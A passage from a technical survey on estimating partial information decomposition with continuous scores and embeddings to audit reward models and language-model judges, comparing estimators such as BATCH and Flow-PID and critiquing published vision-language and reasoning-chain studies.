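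## Estimating the parts from embeddings and continuous scores

Clustering texts discards detail, and recording only which response won discards the size of the reward gap. An auditor can avoid both losses by using the reward itself and representing each text by its embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar texts get similar lists. The new difficulty is that continuous variables may carry infinite information about each other.

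### Why the information can be infinite

A reward model normally gives the same texts the same reward every time. If its inputs and reward both vary continuously, the reward scale can be divided into any number n of intervals with equal probability. The inputs determine which interval the reward falls in, so they carry at least log₂ n bits about the reward. Since n can be arbitrarily large, the mutual information between the inputs and the reward is infinite. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves this for deep networks with continuous inputs and outputs.

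Real texts are discrete, so the information is finite, but it is no more useful. If 1,000 exchanges all receive different rewards, the exchange carries log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits about the reward, regardless of what the model rewards. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) also warns that for finite inputs the information can be constant or otherwise uninformative.

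To get a meaningful figure, the auditor has to reduce the precision of the reward, and the figure depends on how they do this. According to *GILBO* (2018), the sign of a number between −1 and 1 carries 1 bit of information about it, while the 32-bit version that a computer stores carries 26 bits. Sorting rewards into ten equally full bins limits the total information to 3.32 bits, and using a hundred bins raises the limit to 6.64. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) concludes that, for deterministic networks with continuous inputs, such estimates reflect the estimator and the dataset more than the true information.

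Adding random noise to the reward also makes the information finite, but it can change how the judge appears to use the prompt and response. Suppose a score is the sum of a prompt effect and a response effect, which are independent and each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The response effect is the same for every prompt, so the two don't interact. The table gives BROJA's parts in bits for three amounts of noise.

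| Standard deviation of the noise | Redundancy | Each unique part | Synergy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.292 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.792 |
| 0.1 | 0.496 | 0 | 3.329 | 3.826 |
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0 | 6.644 | 7.144 |

The synergy grows without limit as the noise shrinks, because determining a sum precisely requires both of its terms. Either term alone provides at most half a bit of information. Synergy in a continuous score is therefore not evidence that the judge checks whether the response fits the prompt.

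### Rescaling the rewards

For preferences, the noise comes from the Bradley-Terry rule, which turns a reward gap into a probability for a two-way verdict. Such a verdict carries at most 1 bit. The amount of noise depends on the scale of the rewards, so rescaling them can change which part is largest.

Suppose the first response in a pair leads by 10 points under one prompt in ten and trails by 1 point under the other nine. Every pair in the audit has gaps of this kind, and the order is random. The table shows the effect of multiplying all the rewards by a constant.

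| Rewards multiplied by | Response-unique bits | Synergy bits | Noise bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| 1 | 0.073 | 0.171 | 0.756 |
| 10 | 0.531 | 0.468 | 0.001 |

The same response has the higher reward in every row, but synergy falls from nearly all of the information to less than half. At small scales, the logistic curve is almost straight, with σ(g) ≈ ½ + g/4, so each part is approximately the corresponding variance of the reward gap divided by 8 ln 2. The rare 10-point lead then contributes most of the variance, because variance depends on squared gaps. At large scales, only the sign of each gap matters, and the second response wins for 90% of prompts.

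Bradley-Terry training constrains the scale of the rewards, because the probabilities have to match how consistent the labels are. The model's scale is therefore a reasonable choice if its probabilities are accurate. If someone uses the model only to pick the response with the higher reward, the probabilities don't matter, and the auditor should decompose the sign of the reward gap instead. This gives 0.531 and 0.469 bits here at any scale.

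### Gaussian formulas

The simplest estimators for continuous variables assume that the sources and the target are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a normal distribution. The covariances then determine all the mutual informations. For a single score V,

I(X;V) = −½ log₂(1 − R²),

where R² is the share of the score's variance that a linear regression on X explains. Two more regressions, one on Y and one on both sources, give I(Y;V) and I(X,Y;V).

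*Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) explains, crediting Barrett, that BROJA's redundancy for a one-dimensional Gaussian target is the smaller of I(X;V) and I(Y;V). Adding noise to the stronger source can reproduce the weaker source's relationship to the score, so the weaker source is no better for any decision and has no unique information. By the same reasoning, the Blackwell-order measure gives this redundancy too. So does minimum specific information, because the stronger source provides more information about every value of the score. An auditor with one score therefore needs only three regressions, even if the sources are long embeddings.

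The do-calculus measure gives a different answer for the additive score with noise of standard deviation 1: 0.085 bits of redundancy, 0.208 unique bits per source and 0.292 bits of synergy. In *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) object that the smaller-information rule reduces uniqueness to a ranking of the sources, because only the stronger source can have unique information. The objection is reasonable for this score, because its two effects are independent. But BROJA's answer is still correct if the question is whether one source allows better decisions than the other.

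Covariances cannot represent an interaction, which is a more serious problem for an audit. The prompt-following judge's reward gap, 3LP, is uncorrelated with both the requested length L and the longer response's position P, so every R² is zero and the Gaussian formulas give zero for every part of the information. Yet they gave 0.5 bits of synergy for the additive score, which has no interaction. The formulas are therefore unsuitable for testing whether a judge follows the prompt.

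### Several scores and long embeddings

With two or more scores, the smaller-information rule can find redundancy between sources that have nothing in common, as it did for Grader B. BROJA avoids this, but computing it requires a search.

Venkatesh and colleagues restrict the search to Gaussian distributions. They treat the sources as noisy readings of the scores, hold each source's relationship to the scores fixed, and vary the covariance between the two sources' noise. They use gradient descent to search for the covariance that minimises the sources' joint information about the scores, projecting back to a valid covariance matrix after each step. Their method stayed accurate in a test with 128 dimensions per variable.

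They left open whether a non-Gaussian distribution could do better. Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) proved in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* that it cannot, provided each source is jointly Gaussian with the target. Their faster algorithm, Thin-PID, ran more than ten times as fast when both sources had over 100 dimensions, and its errors stayed below 10⁻¹² on examples with known answers.

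Those figures describe the calculation from a known covariance matrix. Estimating the matrix from a sample adds bias, because a regression on many numbers can fit chance variation. If a single score is unrelated to d source dimensions, n items will show about

−½ log₂(1 − d/n) bits

of information. Two 768-number embeddings make d equal to 1,536. With 2,000 items, the apparent total is 1.05 bits, of which the smaller-information rule counts 0.35 as redundancy and 0.70 as synergy. With 10,000 items, the total is still 0.12 bits.

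Venkatesh and colleagues subtract the known bias from the three mutual informations. They then reduce the minimised joint information by the same proportion as the actual joint information. (The expression above includes a factor of ½ that their definition of entropy implies but their printed formula for the bias of an entropy omits.) In tests with 10 dimensions per variable and 100 random samples at each size, the correction brought the parts close to their true values, but Venkatesh and colleagues call it heuristic and do not prove that it removes all the bias.

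For recordings from mouse brains, they first reduced each region's activity to its ten principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. An auditor could reduce embeddings in the same way, but the directions in which texts vary most may not be the ones that affect the reward.

### Closed forms for many sources

Lyu and colleagues extend the do-calculus measure to any number of Gaussian sources. Each source again gets a stand-in that is connected to the others only through the score, so the evidence from the stand-ins simply adds up. For one score with variance s², let sᵢ² be the variance that remains after a regression on source i alone. The variance that remains after seeing all the stand-ins, t², satisfies

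1/t² = 1/s² + Σᵢ (1/sᵢ² − 1/s²).

The total synergy is ½ log₂(t²/u²), where u² is the variance that remains after a regression on all the real sources. For the additive score, s² is 3, each sᵢ² is 2 and u² is 1, so t² is 1.5 and the synergy is 0.292 bits, as reported above.

The formulas also separate synergy by the number of sources it requires. In a test with five sources and 1,000 samples, the average estimates over 50 trials were within 0.0032 bits of the true values. The term for information that required all five sources was −1.30 bits. Because terms can be negative, they can't be read as shares of a total. If the sources determine the score exactly, the formulas work only with a small constant added to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. The result then depends on the size of that constant, just as it depends on the amount of noise.

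BROJA's synergy also has a Gaussian version for many sources. *A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems* (Liardi, Blackburne and colleagues, 2025) computes it by convex optimisation when there is a single score. For several scores, the paper's measure is broader than BROJA's, because it holds fixed only how each source relates to each score separately. The method gave small spurious values when the covariance matrix of the inputs was close to singular, meaning that some inputs were nearly weighted sums of others, as is often the case in long embeddings.

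### One-dimensional features of any shape

*Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables* (Pakman, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues, 2021) drops the Gaussian assumption for variables that are single numbers. In an audit, the sources might be the number of words the prompt requests and the difference in length between the responses, and the target might be the reward gap.

Their method replaces each value with its rank, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This doesn't change the information, because any increasing transformation of a single variable preserves it. The dependence that remains between the variables is called a copula. The method then fits one copula to X and V and another to Y and V, and holds both fixed, as BROJA requires. Only the relationship between X and Y given V can still vary. A small neural network chooses a correlation between X and Y for each value of V, and is trained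 to minimise I(X;V|Y). The minimum is the prompt's unique information.

The results agreed closely with the exact formula for Gaussians. For other distributions, the estimate can be wrong if the fitted copulas have the wrong shape. The estimate is also an upper bound on the minimum, so incomplete training makes the estimated unique part too large and the estimated redundancy too small.

The infinite-information problem affects two of Pakman and colleagues' examples, which use 3,000 samples each. In both, the target is an exact function of two continuous sources. The true joint information is therefore infinite, and so is the synergy, because each source alone carries finite information about the target. The paper still reports each part as a finite share of the total, so those shares must depend on the fitted copulas.

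### Fitting a joint distribution with neural networks

For long embeddings and a verdict with a few possible values, Liang and colleagues developed an estimator of BROJA's parts called BATCH. It works in five steps:

1. Train one classifier to predict the verdict from the prompt and another to predict it from the response.
2. Take a batch of m items and form every combination of their prompts and responses. Two neural networks assign each combination a positive weight for each verdict.
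3. Rescale the rows and columns of this table in turn until they match the classifiers' predictions. This procedure, called Sinkhorn scaling, enforces BROJA's requirement that each source keep its relationship to the verdict.
4. Calculate I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|V) from the table, and adjust the networks to increase it. Its maximum is the redundancy.
5. Repeat with new batches, then calculate the parts from the final tables and an estimate of the actual joint information.

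BATCH doesn't run the judge on the new combinations in step 2. These combinations are part of BROJA's hypothetical distributions, so a large table doesn't replace crossed data.

The method recovered the parts exactly for three logic gates. On artificial high-dimensional data, it found 0.29 of 0.58 bits when all the information was redundant, and 0.30 of 0.56 bits when it was all unique to one source. When all 0.56 bits were synergy, it found only 0.15, along with 0.11 bits of redundancy that did not exist. The classifiers in step 1 are one likely source of error, since the later steps depend on their predictions. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) applied BATCH to models that answer questions about images, with only 1,500 to 3,246 training items per dataset.

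Preferences between responses shown in random order provide a simple check on BATCH. The classifier that sees only the prompt should give each response a probability of one half, and the redundancy should be zero, so any redundancy BATCH estimates is an error. If the auditor has crossed data, the estimator based on the judge's own probabilities avoids these approximations, so BATCH is more useful for grades, where the redundancy may be real.

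### Making the data Gaussian first

Zhao and colleagues use another method, Flow-PID. It relies on normalising flows, which are neural networks whose transformations can be reversed exactly. They train one flow for each variable so that each transformed source is close to jointly Gaussian with the transformed target, then apply Thin-PID. Reversible transformations of the separate variables leave BROJA's parts unchanged, so the only approximation is treating the transformed data as exactly Gaussian.

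They tested the method on Gaussian data that they had distorted with known reversible functions. The table compares the method with a Gaussian estimator applied directly to the distorted data. U₁ and U₂ are the unique parts of the two sources.

| Dimensions of the sources and target | Method | Redundancy | U₁ | U₂ | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | True values | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
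| 2, 2, 2 | Flow-PID | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 2, 2, 2 | Direct Gaussian | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| 100, 60, 2 | True values | 5.71 | 1.01 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 100, 60, 2 | Flow-PID | 4.34 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 100, 60, 2 | Direct Gaussian | 1.48 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.13 |

Flow-PID correctly identified which source had more unique information in both cases, while the direct estimate was wrong both times. But Flow-PID missed about 30% of the total, and more than half of the synergy in the larger case.

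Verdicts with only two possible values are harder, because no smooth reversible function turns two values into a normal distribution. On Liang and colleagues' purely synergistic data, Flow-PID found 0.30 of the 0.56 bits of synergy, twice as much as BATCH, but also 0.12 bits of false redundancy. Its estimates for UR-FUNNY, a dataset that labels clips as funny or not, add up to between 1.26 and 1.45, although a label with two values can carry at most 1 bit.

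Zhao and colleagues regard their higher totals as an improvement, noting that models exceed 75% accuracy on many datasets where BATCH's total is below 0.5. That comparison doesn't show that BATCH's totals are too low, because 75% accuracy with two equally common labels requires only 0.189 bits.

### Nearest neighbours

*Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues, 2023) estimates the shared-exclusions measure without training a network. The method starts from a standard estimator of mutual information, which finds the distance from each item to its k-th closest item, comparing texts and scores together. The estimator then counts how many items lie within that distance by text alone, and how many by score alone. Small counts indicate high information, because items with similar scores then tend to have similar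 texts. To estimate redundancy, the method treats two items' texts as close if either their prompts or their responses are close.

For continuous variables, "either" requires adding the probability densities of the two sources, and a density depends on the units. Doubling every number in a 768-number embedding divides its density by 2⁷⁶⁸. Stretching the prompt embedding far enough brings the redundancy close to I(Y;V), and shrinking it far enough brings the redundancy close to I(X;V). Ehrlich and colleagues recommend choosing the scaling to suit the variables, for instance by standardising them, but no scale is obviously correct for comparing a prompt's embedding with a response's. An earlier paper, *A partial information decomposition for discrete and continuous variables* (2021), defined a version that does not depend on units but, as Ehrlich and colleagues explain, gave no explicit way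 to calculate it.

The measure's problem with irrelevant sources also gets worse. In one example, the target copied the first source with noise of standard deviation 0.01, and the second source was unrelated to both. The irrelevant source had −5.5 bits of unique information, balanced by 5.5 bits of redundancy. In the discrete version, these values were −0.415 and 0.415 bits.

### What an embedding changes

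An embedding is a function of its text, so replacing the texts with embeddings cannot increase the total information about the verdict. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning*, assume that the replacement doesn't reduce the total either. If it does, bits can also move from one part of the decomposition to another.

Suppose a judge reads only the response and fails it if it is in French. Half of the exchanges are entirely in French and half entirely in English, so the full texts of the prompt and response carry 1 bit of redundant information about the verdict. An auditor uses an ordinary embedding for the prompts and a cross-language search embedding for the responses, which gives a text and its translation the same numbers. The response embedding therefore doesn't reveal the language, and the whole bit counts as unique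 to the prompt, which the judge never read. If the auditor uses the cross-language embedding for both texts, neither embedding contains that bit.

Under BROJA's definition, when an embedding discards detail from the response, the redundancy and the response-unique part cannot increase, the prompt-unique part cannot decrease, and the synergy can increase or decrease. An auditor who finds a large prompt-unique part should therefore check whether a more detailed response embedding reduces it.

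Under BROJA, an embedding that gives every text a different vector changes none of the parts, so it can't solve the problem with natural data. If 1,000 response pairs each identify their own prompt, so do their embeddings, and the synergy is still zero. Any positive synergy estimate must come from the estimator, for example because it treats neighbouring embeddings as interchangeable.

The auditor also has to embed the prompt and the responses separately, because the decomposition depends on how the sources are defined. Liang and colleagues showed this by describing the same points in a plane with two different pairs of sources. With horizontal and vertical position, there could be substantial redundancy and synergy. With an angle and a signed distance from the centre, each of which combines the two positions, the redundancy was always zero, although the total information had not changed.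 A language model that reads the prompt before computing the response embedding mixes the sources in a similar way. The embedding could then encode which response has the requested length, and the prompt-following judge's bit of synergy would count as response-unique information.

### Information that a model can use

Mutual information includes every pattern in a text, however hard it is to find, whereas an estimator can only count the patterns it can detect. For a chosen class of predictors F, the usable information in the response pair is

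I_F(Y→V) = H(V) − min E[−log₂ f(V|Y)], over all f in F.

The second term is the lowest average prediction loss that any predictor in the class achieves. If F contains every possible predictor, the difference between the two terms equals I(Y;V). Otherwise it may be lower. For the prompt-following judge, a logistic regression with only separate terms for L and P extracts no information from the two together. Adding their product as a term lets it extract the full bit.

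An embedding can increase usable information even though it can't add information that wasn't in the text. A simple classifier may fail to recognise a polite response from its raw characters but recognise it easily from an embedding. Better results after embedding therefore don't show that the embedding preserved everything in the text.

This distinction can bias an audit toward finding synergy. Suppose the auditor knows the judge's exact probabilities and trains a classifier to predict the verdict from the responses alone. For the length judge, which never reads the prompt, the correct response-unique part is 1 bit. If the classifier identifies the longer response only 90% of the time, it extracts 0.531 bits, and subtracting this from the total leaves 0.469 bits of apparent synergy.

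H(V) minus a classifier's loss on new data is, on average, a lower bound on the information its inputs carry about V. Subtracting the bound for a response-only classifier from an exact total gives an upper bound on the information that the prompt adds. If a second classifier estimates the total, the difference could be too high or too low. An auditor can test for this by training stronger classifiers until the response-only loss stops falling, and by checking how well a classifier given both embeddings reproduces the judge's probabilities.

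The table summarises the estimators. A finite verdict has a limited set of possible values, such as "first" and "second".

| Estimator | Variables | Sources | Definition estimated | Main failure in an audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three regressions | Gaussian, one score | 2 | BROJA | Misses interactions |
| Venkatesh and colleagues | Gaussian, one or more scores | 2 | BROJA | Misses interactions; bias correction is heuristic |
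| Lyu and colleagues | Gaussian, one or more scores | Any number | Do-calculus measure and its extension | Misses interactions; some terms can be negative |
| Liardi and colleagues | Gaussian, one or more scores | Any number | BROJA's total synergy for one score; a broader measure for several | Misses interactions; unstable when inputs nearly repeat each other |
| Pakman and colleagues | Continuous, each a single number | 2 | BROJA | Depends on the fitted copulas |
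| BATCH, from Liang and colleagues | Any sources, finite verdict | 2 | BROJA | Misses much of the synergy and reports some as redundancy |
| Flow-PID, from Zhao and colleagues | Continuous, any dimension | 2 | BROJA | Can exceed the possible total for finite verdicts |
| Ehrlich and colleagues | Continuous, any dimension | Any number | Shared exclusions | Depends on the relative scale of the sources |

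## Uses of the decomposition in machine learning

No published study yet seems to apply PID to a reward model or a language-model judge. Mao and colleagues come close, but they split the reward rather than the information in the verdict. The closest precedent is the work of Xiu and colleagues, who decomposed the answers of 26 vision-language models. These models take two inputs, an image and a question, and return a short answer, much as a judge does. Most steps in the study have a counterpart in an audit of a judge.

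### An image, a question and an answer

Xiu and colleagues applied the decomposition to models from 11 families, with between 0.5 and 90 billion parameters, using the BROJA definition and the BATCH estimator. The two sources were the image and the text of a multiple-choice question. The target was the model's own answer, right or wrong, so the decomposition needed no answer key. The four benchmarks were MMBench (general visual reasoning), POPE (whether an object is present, yes or no), Reefknot (relations between objects) and PMC-VQA (medical images).

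BATCH requires predictions based on each source alone. Xiu and colleagues got these from the model itself by hiding one input at a time. To make the model answer from the question alone, they replaced all the image's embeddings with random noise that had the same mean and spread in every dimension as real image embeddings. They hid the question in the same way.

Xiu and colleagues replaced a model's prediction with equal probabilities if the total probability of the permitted letters fell below 0.3. A model that receives noise may give these letters hardly any probability, and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 would then turn a negligible preference into a confident answer. To find how often a model gives each answer, they averaged its probabilities instead of counting its most likely answers, because counting would have broken every tie the same way, for instance in favour of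 the first letter.

Redundant and image-unique information were mostly small, although POPE had noticeable redundancy. Nearly all the rest was text-unique or synergistic, with larger shares of synergy in MMBench and POPE and more text-unique information in Reefknot and PMC-VQA. The table gives rank correlations across the 26 models.

| Benchmark | Synergy with accuracy | Text-unique part with accuracy | Co-information with accuracy | Synergy with accuracy lost when the image is removed |
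|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.750 | 0.194 | −0.757 | 0.809 |
| POPE | 0.742 | −0.009 | −0.701 | 0.744 |
| Reefknot | 0.357 | 0.313 | −0.348 | 0.459 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.432 | 0.406 | −0.587 | 0.400 |

On the first two benchmarks, models with more synergy tend to be more accurate. On Reefknot the correlation is not significant at the 5% level. Co-information predicts accuracy about as well as synergy on three benchmarks and better on PMC-VQA. This is expected, because co-information is redundancy minus synergy and there is little redundancy. The accuracy result therefore did not need a PID, since co-information can be computed without defining redundancy and synergy separately.

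Some of the correlation may come from answer format. Xiu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if its first token was the right letter. Two older models, InstructBLIP and Fuyu, tend to reply in sentences, which lowers their accuracy. If they also give the letters little probability, the threshold eliminates their information. But format cannot explain all of the correlation. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same analysis on 20 models that included neither of these two. The correlation between synergy and accuracy was at least 0.718 on MMBench, POPE and a third benchmark, MMStar.

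The image-removal check is less independent of the synergy estimate than it appears. The image-unique part plus the synergy equals the total information minus what the text alone provides. Because the image-unique part is close to zero, the synergy mostly measures how much the model's answers change when noise replaces the image. The check measures how much accuracy falls when the image is removed. Both numbers compare the same model with and without the image, so a strong correlation between them is expected. The correlation does show that the changed answers are often worse, which cannot be inferred from the information figures alone.

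Xiu and colleagues also tried three ways of condensing the embeddings and three values of the threshold. For two of the four models tested, the synergy on MMBench was identical to three decimal places every time. But BROJA depends only on how each source relates to the answer, and here those relationships come from the masked predictions. The embeddings only help the estimator's networks search for the right distribution, so condensing them differently should change little. The robustness tests did not vary the noise masking, which matters much more.

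Xiu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure the parts under this masking and not under natural single inputs. They also describe PID as correlational, meaning that its relationships to accuracy and to interventions are associations and not full causal mechanisms.

### The same steps with a judge

For a judge, the prompt would replace the image, the response pair would replace the question, and the verdict would be the answer. Several steps carry over easily because the target is already the judge's own output, a preference has a fixed set of answers, and averaging probabilities makes as much sense for verdicts as for letters. The masking and threshold steps fail.

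Masking the prompt has the same weakness as deleting it, because the judge's verdict on noise need not match its average verdict over real prompts. The table shows the results of the procedure for the length judge and the prompt-following judge when half of the prompts ask for long answers and the order is random.

| Judge | Behaviour with the prompt masked | Response-unique bits | Synergy bits | Correct? |
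|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | picks the longer response | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Length | gives neither permitted letter, so the threshold makes the odds even | 0 | 1 | no |
| Prompt-following | picks at random | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Prompt-following | picks the longer response | 1 | 0 | no |

Each judge can get the other's decomposition without treating real prompts any differently. The second row is quite plausible for a language-model judge, which may say that the question is unreadable instead of choosing.

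The threshold also makes the measured synergy jump. Suppose that, with the prompt masked, the length judge gives the letters 29% of its probability, all of it on the longer response. The rule replaces this with even odds, so the judge appears to have 1 bit of synergy, whereas at 31% it appears to have none. For their main experiments, Fang and colleagues adopted a gentler rule that mixes the prediction with equal probabilities in proportion to how far the total falls short of the threshold. Under this rule, the false synergy would be only 0.12 bits at 29%, but still 0.81 bits at 15%.

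Absolute grades bring a further problem, because masked predictions need not average out to the judge's usual verdicts. Suppose a judge passes 90% of responses but gives even odds whenever the response is masked. The prompt alone then predicts the same thing every time, so it carries no information. Fang and colleagues' formula for a single input compares each prediction with the overall frequencies, which here gives

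½ log₂(0.5/0.9) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.1) = 0.737 bits.

That is more than the 0.469 bits of entropy in the verdict. Xiu and colleagues give a similar example, a question about a car and a window. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's image-only prediction was even across all four options, yet the reported image-unique information was 0.60. This particular error does not affect a preference between options shown in random order, because its overall frequencies are already even.

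The POPE results are another sign that the totals are unreliable. POPE answers are yes or no, so they can carry at most 1 bit, but the four parts Fang and colleagues report add up to more than 1 bit for 16 of their 20 models. The highest sum is 1.38 bits.

If each question's wording occurs with only one image, BROJA's synergy must be zero, as it is for natural preference data. Vision-language studies still find synergy because they mask inputs, which replaces the relationship in the data with the model's reaction to a missing input. An auditor of preferences can instead use crossed data, which requires neither the noise nor the threshold.

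### Decomposing two inputs while a third stays fixed

Fang and colleagues' main experiments concern models that receive video, sound and a written instruction. A full decomposition of three sources would have 18 parts. They instead treated the instruction as context and decomposed the information that video and sound add for someone who already knows it:

I(V;X,Y|T) = Red + Unq(X) + Unq(Y) + Syn,

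where X is the video, Y the sound, T the instruction and V the model's answer.

If a judge's rubric varies, the auditor could hold the rubric fixed, decompose the verdict between prompt and response, and average over rubrics. This measures something different from a decomposition that ignores the rubric. For the judge that fails every response in French, the verdict's bit appears unique to the response if the auditor ignores the rubric. If the auditor knows whether the rubric requires the prompt's language or the other one, the prompt also reveals the verdict, so the bit becomes redundant.

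The experiments used three groups of 1,800 questions each about videos of musical performances. Questions in the first group depend on sound, those in the second depend on vision, and those in the third require both. The table shows the parts of the decomposition and the accuracy for the third group.

| Model | Video-unique | Sound-unique | Synergy | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy without sound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
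| VITA-1.5 7B | 1.35 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 57.8 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 1.42 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 62.0 | 58.0 |

Redundancy was at most 0.004. Fang and colleagues conclude that the models combine sight and sound very little, even on questions written to require it. Removing the sound lowered accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, which supports this conclusion. They also tested this by pairing questions with the wrong video or the wrong soundtrack, and the wrong video hurt performance much more.

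The sizes of the parts are less reliable. For Qwen2.5-Omni 7B they add up to 2.39 bits, but the answer to a four-option question can carry at most 2 bits. The estimator also compares each prediction with the average answer over all questions, whereas the formula above requires the average over items with the same instruction, so some of the measured information may come from the instruction itself.

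In another test, the video and sound stayed the same and only the instruction changed. Synergy in the model's late layers dropped when the question changed from "Is the violin playing the high pitch?" to one about which instrument was playing. This is the same design as crossed data for a judge. It is only an illustrative example, but it separates the effect of the task from the effect of the material, which comparing benchmarks cannot do.

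Fang and colleagues also used PID to weight training examples. They roughly estimated how much each of 3,000 MMBench items contributed to each part of the decomposition. In further training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they tripled the weight of 389 items where the two inputs together made the answer more certain but synergy was low, and halved the weight of 746 items dominated by text. Accuracy on MMStar was 64.3%, compared with 62.0% for equal weights. A simpler method, which picked items by how much the image reduced the uncertainty of the answer, reached 63.0%.

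The gain did not extend to every model. Gemma3-12B relies mostly on text, and the same procedure lowered its accuracy compared with equal weights, from 56.2% to 54.3% on MMStar and from 59.3% to 54.1% on MMMU, a test of college-level subjects. Giving extra weight to items with unused synergy therefore may not teach a reward model to use the prompt.

### Layer by layer

Two groups have followed the parts of the decomposition through the layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Xiu and colleagues applied the model's output layer to the hidden states of earlier layers to see what the model would have answered at each point. Text-unique information built up through the network, then fell sharply at the last layer, where synergy jumped. Fang and colleagues saw a similar late rise in synergy on two more benchmarks.

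Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) found in *How Vision Becomes Language* that information unique to language rose sharply in the late layers while synergy stayed small. At the final layer, 18.05 of 22.28 bits were unique to language and 1.28 bits (5.7%) were synergy, averaged over six types of question. The synergy figure in the paper's abstract is lower, at below 2%.

The results probably disagree mainly because the sources differ. Xiu and colleagues always used the original image and question. Wu and colleagues used the hidden states at the image's positions and at the question's positions, separately for each layer. By the late layers, information from the image has had many opportunities to move into the question's positions. "Language-unique" then describes where the information is stored, not which input it came from. Wu and colleagues also interpret their result this way, as the translation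 of visual evidence into language.

An auditor who used a judge's hidden states as the sources would face the same ambiguity, because the states at the response's positions can already reflect the prompt. Hidden states can show where a judge combines the prompt and the response, but they are the wrong sources for deciding whether it needs both.

Wu and colleagues estimated the parts by transforming the hidden states to be approximately Gaussian and setting redundancy to the smaller of the two amounts of information that the sources each carry alone. Under that rule, one of the unique parts must be zero. Yet for questions about categories, they report 15.40 language-unique bits and 5.31 vision-unique bits in the final layer, which cannot both come from one application of the formula.

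The other problem is the size of the totals. The language source alone would carry an average of 19.6 bits about the target, which an appendix describes as the model's score for the correct answer. If that target were a single Gaussian score, a regression would leave less than two trillionths of its variance unexplained. The model computes its score from its hidden states without noise, so the true information may be infinite, as it can be for a reward model. Wu and colleagues advise caution about the absolute values and rely on the trends.

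They also tested the trends by blocking the attention links that carry information from the image to the question in the newer LLaVA-1.6-7B. They predicted that vision-unique information, synergy and the total would all rise. All three rose for two of the six question types. For questions about spatial relations, one of those two types, the increases were 18.1%, 25.9% and 8.6%, respectively. The total fell slightly for three other types.

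The language-unique part is harder to reconcile with the explanation. If much of it were translated visual evidence, blocking the route should have reduced it, but for the spatial questions it rose from 21.48 to 23.14 bits. Wu and colleagues attribute the rise to compensation by later layers. This makes the hypothesis difficult to refute, since either a rise or a fall would fit it.

Xiu and colleagues also tracked the parts during training, using eight saved versions of LLaVA-1.5. Synergy stayed near zero while training only aligned the image embeddings with the language model, and rose once the model began to learn from instructions about images. An auditor could easily repeat this with a reward model, using the same crossed data at each saved version to see whether dependence on the prompt appears early, late or not at all.

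### Repetition in chains of reasoning

SLIDER, the method in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, looks for steps in a written solution that repeat earlier ones. The sources are the current step and all the steps before it, and the target is the final answer. A step counts as repetitive if its index is positive:

Index = Red − η max{Unq(current step), Syn}.

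The constant η is at least 1. If a step only restates what came before, it has no unique information and no synergy, so the index equals the redundancy.

Information measures are defined on a distribution, which a single solution doesn't provide, so SLIDER has a language model write up to 50 versions of each problem and its solution, with different numbers but the same steps. It then converts each step to an embedding, groups the embeddings into 10 clusters, and computes the parts of the BROJA decomposition with the CVX estimator.

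On a benchmark where annotators had marked redundant steps, the index classified 61.91% of steps correctly, compared with 51.60% for embedding similarity and 48.38% for a measure based on ordinary information gain. It still misclassified more than a third of the steps.

The small samples are a likely cause. The rule of thumb from Lorenz and colleagues requires more than 4,000 samples for 10 clusters per source and 10 for the target, but there are about 50 here. If the clusters were equally common and the steps were unrelated to the answer, a table of 50 items would still appear to contain about 2.8 bits of information.

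A sensitivity test on one problem, with 1,000 versions, gave similar evidence. When the number of clusters rose from 10 to 20, the synergy at one step rose from 0.118 to 0.335, while redundancy rose only from 0.362 to 0.503. Some of that rise may be due to sampling bias. The same part remained the largest at all three steps tested, which is somewhat reassuring about the ranking of the parts. But the index depends on the differences between the parts, which are less robust.

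The developers also checked SLIDER on an artificial problem where they knew what to expect. The first step computes 3x, the second computes 2y, and the answer is their sum. As they corrupted one step more often, its unique information and the synergy fell, while the other step's unique information rose.

Across whole solutions, the number of repetitive steps had a rank correlation of between 0.73 and 0.95 with solution length for three models on school mathematics problems. But longer solutions usually have more steps, so this number would rise with length even if the share of repetitive steps never changed. The correlations also use averages over groups of solutions of similar length, which removes most of the variation between individual solutions.

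In a training experiment, models that learned from solutions with fewer repetitive steps wrote shorter solutions with comparable accuracy. Solutions with fewer repetitive steps also tend to be shorter, which could produce much of this effect by itself.

SLIDER acts as a judge but does not decompose one. Its method of turning one item into a distribution could still help an auditor examine a single disputed verdict. The auditor could write several versions of the prompt and several versions of the responses, then run the judge on every combination. Changing the prompt and responses together, as SLIDER does, would recreate the problem with natural data, because each response would fit only its own prompt.

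### Image generators, fairness and distillation

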